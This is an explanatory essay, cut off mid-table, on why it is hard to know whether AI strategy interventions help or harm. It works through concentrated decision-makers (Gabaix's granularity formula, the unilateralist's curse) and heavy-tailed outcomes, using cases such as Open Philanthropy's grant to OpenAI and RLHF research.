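# How a Few Decision-Makers and Extreme Outcomes Make It Hard to Know Whether an AI Strategy Helps or Harms

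## What it means not to know whether an AI strategy helps or harms

Many people now try to influence how artificial intelligence develops. Philanthropists fund safety research, officials write rules for the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models), and engineers decide which of those labs to join or avoid. Most of them want to make a catastrophe less likely, but they often cannot agree on whether a given action raises or lowers the risk. One explanation is that a handful of companies, governments and individuals decide so much that outcomes depend on their personal choices, and that the stakes are so extreme that even a small action can do great good or great harm.

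### A disputed grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support and a seat on OpenAI's board for its own executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who would oversee safety and governance jointly with one other board member. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on the money. Karnofsky lived in the same house as two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy, and was engaged to the sister of one of them.

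People disagree about whether the grant to OpenAI reduced risk. Defenders point to a board member who pressed early for attention to safety. Critics hold that the grant helped build the company whose chatbot, ChatGPT, later set off a race. In the forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a participant who had reviewed messages from the time and talked with Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without the grant at effectively zero. The participant thought it more likely that OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit arm earlier. If so, the grant slightly delayed the commercial turn that critics blame it for.

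Another participant replied that money buys luck in research, and pictured an urn from which each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of yielding a breakthrough. With these made-up numbers, thirty draws give a 26 percent chance of success. But OpenAI could already afford a thousand draws, since its first donors had pledged up to $1 billion, and thirty more would raise its chance by only about a thousandth of a percentage point. The estimated harm therefore depends heavily on what else OpenAI could have spent. The benefit is no more certain because, as the first participant noted, it is hard to establish what any one board member changed.

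People disagree in a similar way about safety research by AI lab employees. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers at OpenAI worked on it as a step towards models that do what people intend, and OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic estimated in early 2023 that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as roughly $10 billion of extra investment would have, and credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. A researcher defending the work replied that other training methods would have done nearly as well, and that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed human-level AI by perhaps one to four weeks. The researcher accepted that a speed-up counts as harm, but the two still disagreed about how large it was and whether the gain in safety was larger.

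Safety research could also backfire without improving a product. The forum post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* (2026), whose title uses the slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, argues that without regulation, only cautious labs adopt new safeguards, which slows them down and lets reckless labs take the lead. It argues that the same research does good if governments enforce the safeguards on everyone. The post concedes that its weakest premise is perhaps that caution slows a lab down. *AI Safety* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It gives the example of a rock climber whose equipment prevents a fall at four feet but lets her climb to a height from which a fall is far worse. Similarly, a safety measure that only postponed an AI system's first failure until the system was more powerful would do harm. This argument holds only if failure is coming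 anyway, which is a large assumption.

### Why a large funder held back

The *sign* of an action is positive if it does more good than harm, and negative if it does more harm than good. *Sign uncertainty* is not knowing which it is. A *nudge* is an action that is small compared with the system it acts on, such as a grant, a hire or a piece of advice. Even $30 million was a nudge by that standard, since the critic in the RLHF dispute guessed that investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion.

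Luke Muehlhauser led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance (the laws, norms and institutions that shape how AI affects society). In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, he explained in 2020 that the funder had left many goals alone because of "sign uncertainty", or doubt about whether achieving a goal would be good or bad. He gave two main examples. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might favour development in states with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might bring economic growth and more cooperative politics, or it might leave less time to prepare. The funder also doubted whether it could achieve such goals, but sign uncertainty often lowered a goal's expected value so far that the funder did not prioritise it. Open Philanthropy instead funded training, advice, research into which goals were worth pursuing,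 and work on a few goals its staff had become confident in.

Each example involves two plausible mechanisms that work against each other, and neither example depends on anyone's personality. Muehlhauser also remarked that sign uncertainty had come up more often in AI governance grants than in grants for technical research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend. This is one grantmaker's impression, not a count, but it counts against explaining sign uncertainty by high stakes alone, because both kinds of grant aim to prevent the same catastrophes.

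By April 2023 Muehlhauser was more willing to take a position. In a post for Open Philanthropy he tentatively favoured twelve US policy goals, including licences for developing frontier models, but warned that there were many ways they could still prove harmful on balance. One goal was funding safety research, which he cautioned could widen the gap between what AI systems can do and what anyone can check if the funder specified the work too loosely. More recently, Marsh reports in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that some proposals look excellent until one traces their effects through a scenario.

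### Cluelessness and crucial considerations

Philosophers call this general predicament cluelessness. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), distinguishes a simple form from a complex one. Helping an old lady across the road delays strangers by a few seconds, which changes which children they conceive, and a descendant of one of those children may become a murderous dictator. But not helping her could just as plausibly lead to a dictator. These possibilities cancel out in expected value, and Greaves concludes that simple cluelessness is harmless. Complex cluelessness arises when we have specific reasons to think one option's remote effects would be better, different reasons to think the other's would be, and no clear way to weigh them. Bednets against malaria save children's lives, but they also change the size of the population, which might be good or bad. Muehlhauser's question about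 regulation has the same form. Lok Lam Yim, in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), denies that the distinction holds and thinks the problem is worse than Greaves allows. Trammell, in *Simplifying cluelessness* (2019), warns that options can have a wide range of possible values without our being clueless about them.

A related idea is the *crucial consideration*, a fact or argument that would overturn a conclusion about where to direct one's efforts. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, compares finding one to a hiker discovering that the compass needle has come loose, which makes every earlier correction of the route worthless. Someone might favor funding nanotechnology because it could improve medicine, then oppose it because it could produce new weapons, then favor it again because irresponsible people will otherwise build it first, then oppose it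 again because responsible people are already ahead and more money only shortens the time to prepare. Bostrom calls the answer to "Do we want more or less of it?" the sign of a parameter, and here the sign of nanotechnology funding changes with each new consideration. Even a secretary who sets up a mailing list for a computer science department might make the world worse in expectation by speeding up AI a little.

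Bostrom suggested four possible causes: people have little experience of pursuing goals on so vast a scale, the goals are hard to define, the tools for thinking about them are new, and humanity may be close to a pivot point in history. Only the last resembles the explanation based on concentrated power and extreme stakes.

### A good bet can lose

An action's *realised sign* is whether it turned out good or bad. Its *expected sign* is whether it is good or bad on average, over all the ways it might turn out, given what people knew beforehand. Greaves makes the same distinction using the terms "objective" and "subjective" betterness.

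A worked example from Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* makes this concrete. A $1 million grant has a 40 percent chance of doing nothing, a 40 percent chance of doing 100 units of good and a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is

(0.4 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = +20.

The expected value is positive, even though one such grant in five does harm. A funder who makes this grant and sees it do harm has made a good bet and lost. Likewise, OpenAI's actions after 2017 cannot by themselves show whether the 2017 grant was a mistake. If the 20 percent chance of harm were instead a chance of no effect, the expected value would be +40. The possible harm lowers that value, so a funder with a high bar may turn down a goal that might do harm while still expecting it to do good on average.

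When the probabilities are uncertain, the sign of the expected value can be uncertain too. Suppose the chance of benefit is 40 percent and the chance of harm is somewhere between 10 and 50 percent. The expected value then lies anywhere from +30 to −10, so nobody can say whether the grant is a good bet.

The effect of an action can be written as V = d + N, where d is the effect that people can foresee and N is everything else, averaging zero. If d is 1 and N follows a bell curve, the expected value is 1 whatever the standard deviation of N. But the action turns out well 84 percent of the time if the standard deviation is 1, and only 54 percent of the time if it is 10.

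### The two claims under test

The first claim is that with *few actors*, personal choices do not average out. One person's rashness offsets another's caution among thousands of decision-makers, but among five, a single change of mind may decide the result. Fewer actors therefore widen the spread of N and make its realised sign harder to predict. The wider spread does not by itself change the expected sign. To explain doubt about the expected sign, a defender of the claim has to show that the nudge itself changes what some pivotal actor does (someone whose choice could change the overall outcome) and that nobody can tell beforehand in which direction. For example, a new board member might make a chief executive more careful, or might make a reckless plan look respectable. The choice also has to be idiosyncratic, because it hardly matters who holds a post if anyone in it would give way to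 the same commercial pressure.

The second claim is that *extreme stakes* make small effects large in either direction. This alone explains why people care about the sign, but not why they don't know it. If every payoff in the $1 million grant were multiplied by a million, the expected value would rise from +20 to +20 million and stay positive. Higher stakes can affect the sign only when they enlarge the part of the effect whose direction is unknown. Suppose an action has a sure benefit of 1 unit and a one-in-a-thousand chance of tipping some larger outcome in an unknown direction. If the larger outcome is worth 100 units, the side effect adds or subtracts 0.1 on average, and the action is good either way. If it is worth 10,000 units, the side effect adds or subtracts 10, so its direction determines whether the action is good. Someone who gave the two directions exactly even odds would still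 arrive at +1, so the claim also requires real reasons on both sides, of the kind that Greaves describes. It also requires harms that can grow as large as the benefits, which raises the question of whether bad outcomes have a heavy tail too, with extremes common enough to dominate the average.

There might also be less dramatic reasons why it is hard to know whether a strategy helps or harms. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering (the work of building and training AI models) to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A month's delay gives safety research more time, and in Gan's illustrative numbers each month of learning cuts the remaining danger by about 8 percent. But delay also adds a month of living with dangerous systems. In the main scenario, the learning matters more,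 so delay helps. If all the danger comes at a constant rate from having the systems, and none from advancing them, delay does harm. The labs in the model are identical and it leaves out their leaders' temperaments, so uncertainty about a few quantities is enough to make it unclear whether delay helps or harms. Gan also finds that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule that binds all three, which suggests that even when there are very few actors, one actor's choice may not decide the outcome.

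This problem also arises outside AI. Greaves notes that a government deciding whether to go to war, or a student choosing a degree, also faces good reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them. Anyone who blames the problem on having few decision-makers and extreme stakes has to show that these make AI strategies harder to judge than such ordinary cases.

Several kinds of evidence can test whether having few decision-makers and extreme outcomes makes an AI strategy's effect hard to judge. Formal models show how quickly individual choices stop cancelling out as the number of actors falls, and when rare outcomes determine an average. Statistical studies of leaders estimate how different events would have been under someone else, and measures of concentration show how few people actually make decisions about AI. Case histories trace particular decisions, while forecasts, war games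 and surveys of experts on AI governance goals record where informed people disagree about whether an action helps or harms. Primary education and public health offer a comparison because many actors each have a small influence there. If specialists in those fields are wrong just as often about whether their programmes help or harm, a shortage of decision-makers cannot be the main cause.

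## Theory: why individual choices stop averaging out when actors are few

The arithmetic behind the few-actors claim comes from economic research on whether single companies can move a whole economy. *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) showed that they can when a few firms are very large, because the good and bad years of different firms then mostly fail to offset each other. Many had assumed that they would offset each other because an economy has millions of firms.

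### Gabaix's formula

Gabaix starts with an economy of firms that have no dealings with one another. Each year a firm's output changes by a random percentage, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ, the firm's volatility. One firm's luck has no bearing on another's. To get the growth of the whole economy, multiply each firm's growth rate g by its share w of total output and add up the results:

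growth of the economy = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃ + …

The variance of a quantity is the square of its standard deviation. Multiplying a quantity by w multiplies its variance by w², and the variances of unrelated quantities add up. The variance of the economy's growth is therefore

σ²w₁² + σ²w₂² + σ²w₃² + … = σ² × H,

where H is the sum of the squared shares. Taking the square root gives Gabaix's result:

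volatility of the economy = σ × √H.

H is the *concentration index*, which economists call the Herfindahl index. It equals 1 if a single firm produces everything. If four equal firms do, each has a share of 0.25 and H is 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. Dividing 1 by H gives the *effective number* of firms, which is 4 in this case and falls below the actual number whenever some firms are larger than others. (Gabaix uses "herfindahl" for the square root of H, so readers have to square the published figures to get the index.)

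Gabaix estimated σ at 12 percent a year for the 100 largest American firms. In an economy of a million equal firms, √H is one thousandth, so the economy would vary by only 0.012 percent a year. Real economies vary by about 1 percent, which is why economists usually looked for causes that hit every firm at once, such as wars or inflation. But with the actual sales of American firms in 2008, √H was 5.3 percent, which gives a volatility of about 0.63 percent, the same as in an economy of about 360 equal firms. This figure covers only productivity, and when firms become more productive they also hire and invest more. Gabaix estimated that this multiplies the effect by 2.6, to 1.7 percent.

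Gabaix also compared the formula with year-by-year data. Shocks specific to the 100 largest firms seemed to explain about a third of the variation in American output growth. This is weaker evidence than the derivation, because a large firm may do badly as a result of a recession instead of causing one. Gabaix tried to remove such common causes by subtracting the average growth of large firms, or of large firms in the same industry, but conceded that no general method can separate them from firm-specific shocks.

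### Why a long list of actors may not help

An economy with millions of firms can behave like one with a few hundred because firm sizes roughly follow Zipf's law: the second-largest firm is half the size of the largest, the third is a third of its size, and so on. Let N be the number of firms, and let the smallest have size 1. The largest then has size N, and all of them together have size

N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N).

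The sum in brackets is close to ln N, the natural logarithm of N, so the largest firm's share is roughly 1/ln N. Small firms contribute almost nothing to H because their shares are squared, so √H shrinks at the same rate as the largest firms' shares, in proportion to 1/ln N. This is slower than the 1/√N rate for firms of equal size.

Going from 10,000 firms to a million cuts volatility by a factor of ten if the firms are equal in size. Under Zipf's law it cuts volatility by only a third, because volatility then falls in proportion to 1/ln N, and ln N rises only from 9.2 to 13.8. When Gabaix simulated a million firms with Zipf sizes, √H was typically 12 percent, which gives a volatility of 1.4 percent, compared with 0.012 percent for equal firms. The square-root rule holds only when giant firms are rare enough for the variance of firm size to be finite.

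Comparisons between countries fit this. Smaller countries have fewer firms, so their largest ones matter more; the dairy company Fonterra accounts for a fifth of New Zealand's exports. Di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012), in *Country Size, International Trade, and Aggregate Fluctuations in Granular Economies*, found that a country with 0.5 percent of world output, such as Poland or South Africa, is about twice as volatile as the United States. Across 143 countries, a country twice the size of another is about 9 percent less volatile on average. If all firms were equal in size and larger countries just had more of them, the difference would be 29 percent.

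The formula also assumes that a large firm's growth is as erratic, in percentage terms, as a small firm's. Suppose Walmart doubled its number of supermarkets and each new one had its own independent luck. That luck would average out within Walmart, and the company's size would not matter. Gabaix argues that the new supermarkets instead inherit Walmart's shocks, and in the data large firms are at most slightly steadier than small ones. Similarly, a frontier lab with thousands of employees counts as one actor only if a few decisions at the top determine what the rest do. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, found that stock returns varied more at companies whose chief executives had more power.

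### Five actors instead of a thousand

Gabaix's formula applies to AI only by analogy. Here w is an actor's share of influence over how AI develops, and g is how much good or harm the actor does in response to some nudge. Influence, unlike sales, has no agreed unit. Gabaix could also rely on a theorem that sales are the right weights for adding up firms' productivity. Nobody has such a theorem for influence, and the effects of several labs' decisions may not be additive.

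Suppose a funder pays for advice to everyone who makes important decisions about AI, and each actor's response is drawn independently from a bell curve with an average of +0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. The total effect then averages +0.1 however many actors there are, and its standard deviation is √H.

With 1,000 equal actors, H is 0.001 and the standard deviation is 0.032. The average lies more than three standard deviations above zero, so the advice does harm overall only about 0.08 percent of the time. Now suppose there are five actors, who hold 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent of the influence:

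H = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.285.

The effective number of actors is 3.5, the standard deviation is 0.53, and the advice does harm about 43 percent of the time.

The advice is a good bet in both cases because its expected effect is positive. Most of the rise in the chance of harm comes well before the number of actors falls to five, so in this example, whether one person controls AI or five do makes little difference to that chance. The chance of harm is 16 percent with a hundred equal actors, 38 percent with ten, and 46 percent with a single actor who has all the influence.

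The numbers also depend on the average response being small. If it were +1 instead of +0.1, the five actors would produce a harmful total only 3 percent of the time. Having few actors makes it hard to predict whether the total will be helpful or harmful only when the foreseeable benefit is small compared with how unpredictable each actor is. This may well be true of a conversation with a chief executive about safety, but nobody has measured it.

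### When the actors move together

So far the actors have responded independently. Let r be the correlation between any two actors' responses, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they move in lockstep. Each pair of actors now adds 2 × r × (one share) × (the other share) to the variance. Because the shares sum to 1, all the pairs together add r × (1 − H), and the variance of the total becomes

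H + r(1 − H) = r + (1 − r)H.

Adding actors shrinks H, but it does nothing to the r that stands alone. The chance that the advice does harm changes as follows:

| Correlation between actors | 1,000 equal actors | Five unequal actors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08% | 43% |
| 0.02 | 25% | 43% |
| 0.07 | 35% | 43% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 44% |

At a correlation of 0.2, a thousand actors average out no better than five equal independent ones, so the contrast between many actors and few nearly disappears. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, similarly concluded that estimates from a set of dependent sources are worth those from a smaller number of independent ones. Most of the averaging is already lost at correlations far below 0.2. Gabaix found average correlations of 0.02 to 0.07 among the largest American firms, depending on the measure,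 and 0.02 is enough to raise the thousand-actor figure from almost nothing to 25 percent.

Doubt about whether a nudge is good on average enters the formula in the same way, because a mistake about the average applies to every actor at once. If a method of teaching reading is bad, the harm does not cancel out when a thousand schools adopt it. Open Philanthropy's doubts about regulation were of this kind, and having more labs would not have settled them.

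There is reason to think that AI labs' choices are highly correlated. The labs compete for the same customers and investors, so each lab's options depend on what the others do. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safety measures fell behind. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification was a collective action problem, in which the risk depends on what every frontier developer does. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* noted that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. But on one Saturday in September, the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

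Endorsing a slowdown does not mean that one will happen. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed competition, profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles, and Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought the labs' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Two episodes are also far too few to estimate a correlation. But independent decision-makers would rarely reverse themselves on the same day.

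If competitive pressure pushes in a known direction and any chief executive would give in to it, it is part of the average response. If nobody knows which way it will push, for example because rivals might either copy a lab's new safety rule or take advantage of it, the pressure adds to r. In both cases the difficulty would remain with fifty labs instead of five, and someone trying to predict the effect of a nudge would learn more from studying the market than the personalities of the people in charge.

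Rivals may also offset one another. If one lab slows down and its competitors take over its customers, their responses are negatively correlated. Anthropic's policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, warns that if only one developer paused, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace". With a correlation of −0.2, the five actors would do harm 40 percent of the time instead of 43, because the others partly undo what each one does.

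However, actors who move together may be following one member of the group. Gabaix describes a model, developed with Carvalho, in which every shock starts at an individual firm and spreads through firms' demand for one another's products. Over 90 percent of the variation in output then looks like a common movement, although there is no common cause. Something similar may have happened in September 2026, when the labs made their statements after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about AI. If the resignation changed one lab's position and the others then followed, one person's choice moved the whole industry. But if the labs had all come to fear the same thing, the resignation may have affected only the timing of their statements. The correlation would be high in both cases, so a high correlation does not by itself show that individuals don't matter.

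### Why centralised decisions vary more

Gabaix takes firm sizes as given and treats each firm's luck as random. Sah and Stiglitz (1991), in *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations*, asked what happens when the people in charge also choose who comes next. In their model, managers are either good or bad at picking people, and good managers are more likely to appoint other good managers. Each manager in a decentralised system appoints only his own successor, while a single boss appoints everybody in a centralised one.

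Suppose there are two posts, and that a good manager appoints another good manager 90 percent of the time, while a bad manager does so 30 percent of the time. In the long run, each post has a good manager 75 percent of the time. Centralisation doesn't change this average, but it raises the chance that both managers are good from 56 to 63 percent and the chance that both are bad from 6 to 13 percent.

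This happens because the same boss chose both managers, so their quality is correlated. Sah and Stiglitz show that, with two posts, this correlation accounts for the whole difference in variance. Here, having few decision-makers produces the correlation, whereas in the earlier example correlation made many actors behave like few.

Two systems with the same average number of good managers can still differ in their average results. The centralised system does worse on average if each extra good manager adds less than the one before, and better if each adds more. In the two-post example, if one good manager is enough to prevent a disaster, the decentralised system prevents it 94 percent of the time and the centralised one 87 percent. If prevention takes two good managers, the figures are 56 and 63 percent, so centralisation is safer. Whether it is better to have few or many people deciding about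 AI therefore depends partly on whether one careful actor can prevent a catastrophe or one careless actor can cause it.

Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, applied the idea to governments. A fortune invested by one manager has the same average return as one split equally among a hundred managers of similar ability, but its value swings more. Similarly, a country that gives one person great authority may get Lee Kuan Yew or Idi Amin. Sah adds that a very bad leader can push a country below a threshold from which it takes many years to recover, so over time the larger swings can also lower the average. *Democracy and the Variability of Economic Performance* (2002) provides some evidence for the conjecture about volatility. It found that the fastest-growing and the slowest-growing countries were both more likely to be autocracies.

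### Few people can be persuaded one at a time

When there are few decision-makers, their total effect is harder to predict without knowing them individually, but learning about just one or two can remove much of the uncertainty. In the five-actor example, the two largest actors account for 88 percent of the variance in the total effect. Someone who knew exactly how those two would respond, but only the average response of the other three, would misjudge the sign of the total effect only about 11 percent of the time. With a thousand equal actors, learning how two would respond would remove just 0.2 percent of the variance.

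An insider can also try to change how the actors respond. If persuasion raised the average response of the two largest actors from +0.1 to +0.5, the chance of harm would fall from 43 to 24 percent. Persuading two actors out of a thousand could not reduce the chance of harm that much.

It is doubtful how well this works in practice. Open Philanthropy had a seat on OpenAI's board and close personal ties to its researchers, and people still disagree about whether its grant helped. People with the opposite aim can also lobby the same five people. Sah considers the related argument that a society with few leaders will take more trouble to choose them well. Imperial China examined candidates for its bureaucracy on that principle for some two thousand years. Sah replies that candidates learn to pass the test, and that nobody can fully foresee which qualities a leader will need. A larger group is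 more likely to include someone with the right ones.

### More actors, more chances for a rash one

In Gabaix's formula the outcome is a weighted average of what everyone does. Some outcomes depend instead on the most extreme actor. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, but it took only one, the landowner Thomas Austin. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. If any member of a group can take an action alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about it, and the most optimistic member of a large group is likely to be badly wrong.

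In their model everyone wants the common good, but each person estimates the value of a project with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Suppose that the project's true value is −1 and that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone goes ahead wrongly 16 percent of the time. For a group of n people the chance that at least one does so is

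1 − 0.84ⁿ,

which is about 50 percent for four people and 97 percent for twenty. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action.

The curse counts against the idea that more actors would make AI safer, at least where one lab could do irreversible harm by itself. It does not show that more actors make outcomes harder to predict. The bad project almost certainly goes ahead with twenty people, but has about a 50% chance with four. Talking one person out of the project lowers the chance that it happens by about 9 percentage points in a group of four, and by less than 1 point in a group of twenty. On this point the model supports the few-actors claim, since the result is most uncertain, and most sensitive to one person's decision, when only a handful of people can act.

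Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, had already described the other side of the curse, which is that independent action also lets more good projects through. They compared two firms that can each accept a project independently with two offices that must both approve it. Suppose each decision-maker accepts 80 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones. The independent firms carry out 96 percent of the good projects and 51 percent of the bad, while the two offices carry out 64 percent of the good and 9 percent of the bad. Independent action is therefore better when missing a good idea does more harm than trying a bad one. This is often true of new products, but it is hard to believe of projects that could cause a catastrophe.

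The curse also applies in reverse when any one member can block what the others want, as each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can. Suppose a joint slowdown has a true value of +1 and needs the consent of four labs that judge it with the same errors as before. About half the time, at least one of them wrongly refuses. With twenty labs, they would almost never all agree. Collective restraint is therefore easier to reach when there are few labs, even if every lab means well.

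Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in such situations hold a vote, defer to an existing institution, or require a more favourable estimate before acting alone. If the values of possible projects are themselves spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, each person should act only on an estimate above 0.54 when two people can act, and above 1 when four can. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people who make this allowance largely escape the problem, so the curse is not inherent to collective action. Another post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, objects that acting alone has often done good. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly favour conformity. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them would probably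 have voted against leaking them. But Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember such successes better than the failures.

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested how people actually behave in eight experiments with 1,518 participants, who included AI researchers, doctors and elected policymakers. Participants usually acted alone too often, as the model predicts. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a disaster, which made them more careful when only a few people could act and knew the stakes were high. Frontier labs are in roughly that position, so the curse may be weaker among them than the model's figures imply, unless competition makes each lab think a rival will go ahead anyway.

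## Theory: how rare extreme outcomes can decide the sign

In the example of advice to five AI decision-makers, each response followed a bell curve, on which very large responses almost never occur. That assumption is doubtful if a small action occasionally helps to prevent or cause a catastrophe. The advice in the example did good on average, but nobody could tell whether it would turn out well. If rare extreme outcomes are possible, nobody may be able to tell whether a type of project does good on average, even if nearly every such project turns out well.

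### Thin and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the part far from its centre. Human height has thin tails. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman notes that the tallest man on record was less than five times as tall as the shortest. But New York has at least 150,000 times as many people as the smallest American town.

A tail is heavy if the chance of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The best-known example is the *power law*, in which the relative frequency of outcomes of size x is

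p(x) = C × x^(−α).

Here C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and α is the *exponent*. A smaller α means a heavier tail. If m is the smallest size at which the law holds, the chance of an outcome larger than x is (m/x)^(α − 1). With an α of 2, doubling x halves this chance. On a bell curve, moving x from two to four standard deviations above the average makes the chance about 700 times smaller, and moving it from four to eight makes it 50 billion times smaller.

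Some power laws have no finite mean. Suppose α is 2 and the smallest outcome is 1. Outcomes between 1 and 10 contribute 2.3 to the mean. Those between 10 and 100 are ten times larger but ten times rarer, so they contribute another 2.3. Each later tenfold band also adds 2.3, so the total grows without limit. If α is 3, the bands contribute 1.8, 0.18, 0.018 and so on, which add up to 2. In general, the mean exists only if α is greater than 2, and then equals m(α − 1)/(α − 2). Applying the same reasoning to squared outcomes shows that the variance exists only if α is greater than 3.

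Many real quantities fall below these limits. Newman estimates an α of 2.3 for the populations of American cities, which gives them a mean but no variance, and 1.8 for the intensity of wars, which gives them neither. We can still average the wars on record, but a much larger war will eventually shift that average, so the average for one century is a poor guide to the next.

If good and bad outcomes both had an α of 2 or less, the expected value would be infinity minus infinity, which has no sign. Less extreme cases are still hard to learn from. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018) calculates how many observations it takes to average out noise as well as 30 observations from a bell curve do. It takes 543 for a power law with an α of 4, which has a finite mean and variance, and more than a billion for one with an α of about 2.14, where a fifth of the cases account for four fifths of the total.

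### Three arguments for a heavy tail of harm

The effective altruism movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. In *Counterproductive Altruism*, Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) argue that much of the movement's appeal depends on the *heavy tail hypothesis*, the claim that the best projects do orders of magnitude more good than average ones. They say the usual arguments for it also support a heavy tail of harm. If they are right, a class of projects can do harm overall even if almost every project in it does good, and its most famous successes are a poor guide to the class's value. Stopping someone else's disastrous project would also be among the best things an altruist could do.

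*How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, collects cost-effectiveness estimates from many fields, including some for harmful projects. One set, from the Washington State Institute for Public Policy, covers about 370 American social policies, about 70 of which made people worse off. Those 70 did an average of $8 of harm per dollar spent, and the worst 2.5 percent of them did $140. But the helpful policies returned an average of $22 per dollar, so the average over all the policies was still about +$16. Although the harm had a heavy tail, it offset less than a tenth of the total benefit.

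Harmful results were rare in health. But researchers mostly test programmes that someone already thinks are promising, so the record may leave out some failures, and none of these policies could have caused a global catastrophe. Kokotajlo and Oprea therefore need arguments besides this kind of evidence, and they offer three.

Their crowding-out argument starts with an ambitious goal that someone else might reach anyway. A new project may discourage a more competent group from trying. If the project then fails, the loss is as large as the gain from success would have been. Let a be the chance that somebody reaches the goal without the project, and b the chance that somebody reaches it with the project. The project's value is

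(b − a) × the value of the goal.

The argument shows that b can be lower than a. But a project can't take away more chance of success than there was to begin with. If others had at most a 2 percent chance of reaching the goal, crowding them out can lower that chance by at most 2 percentage points. The danger is greater where capable people are already at work, for example if a new AI safety institute hires researchers away from a better one. Kokotajlo and Oprea accept that crowding out may be less likely than someone else reaching the goal anyway. The project does harm on average only if it is more likely to prevent a success than to add one.

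The data-generating-process argument is based on how effects arise. For example, the good done by a malaria programme depends on how many bednets it delivers, how many people sleep under them, how many infections each net prevents and how often an infection kills. Multiplying many independent factors tends to produce a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the outcome follows a bell curve. A log-normal distribution is formally heavy-tailed, but how much the tail matters depends on the standard deviation of the logarithm. The top 1 percent of projects account for 37 percent of the total if the standard deviation is 2, but only 1.3 percent if it is 0.1.

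However, a product of positive numbers is always positive, so this process cannot produce harm unless at least one factor can be negative. Suppose instead that multiplication determines only the size of a project's effect, and that whether the effect is good or bad is determined separately. If 10 percent of projects do harm whatever their size, the tail of harm is heavy but only a ninth as thick as the tail of benefit, so the average stays positive. The average can turn negative only if harm is more common among the largest effects. For example, suppose 99 percent of projects have an effect of size 1, and a tenth of these do harm, while the other 1 percent have an effect of size 1,000. If a tenth of the large effects are harmful too, the average is +8.8. If 55 percent of them are, the average is −0.2, even though nearly nine in ten projects still do good. Multiplication gives no reason to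 expect either that harm is equally common at all sizes or that it is more common among the largest effects.

Finally, according to the burden-of-proof argument, if nobody has studied a project, we should consider effects across many orders of magnitude, including enormous harm. This wide range describes our ignorance, not the projects. A thousand unstudied projects might all do exactly one unit of good. We also don't know what would happen without them. As with Greaves's old lady crossing the road, unknown harms and unknown benefits cancel out unless there is a specific reason to expect one or the other. The argument is a good reason to do research before acting, but not a reason to expect more harm than good. It is still relevant to sign uncertainty, which is itself a kind of ignorance.

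### A project that goes well 99 times in 100

Imagine a type of project that does 1 unit of good in 98 percent of cases, 1,000 units of good in 1 percent and 1,000 units of harm in the remaining 1 percent. Now suppose that the chance of disaster is really 1.1 percent, and that the extra tenth of a percentage point comes out of the mild cases:

| Outcome | Original chance | Contribution to mean | Revised chance | Contribution to mean |
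|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 98% | +0.98 | 97.9% | +0.979 |
| +1,000 | 1% | +10 | 1% | +10 |
| −1,000 | 1% | −10 | 1.1% | −11 |
| Mean | | +0.98 | | −0.021 |

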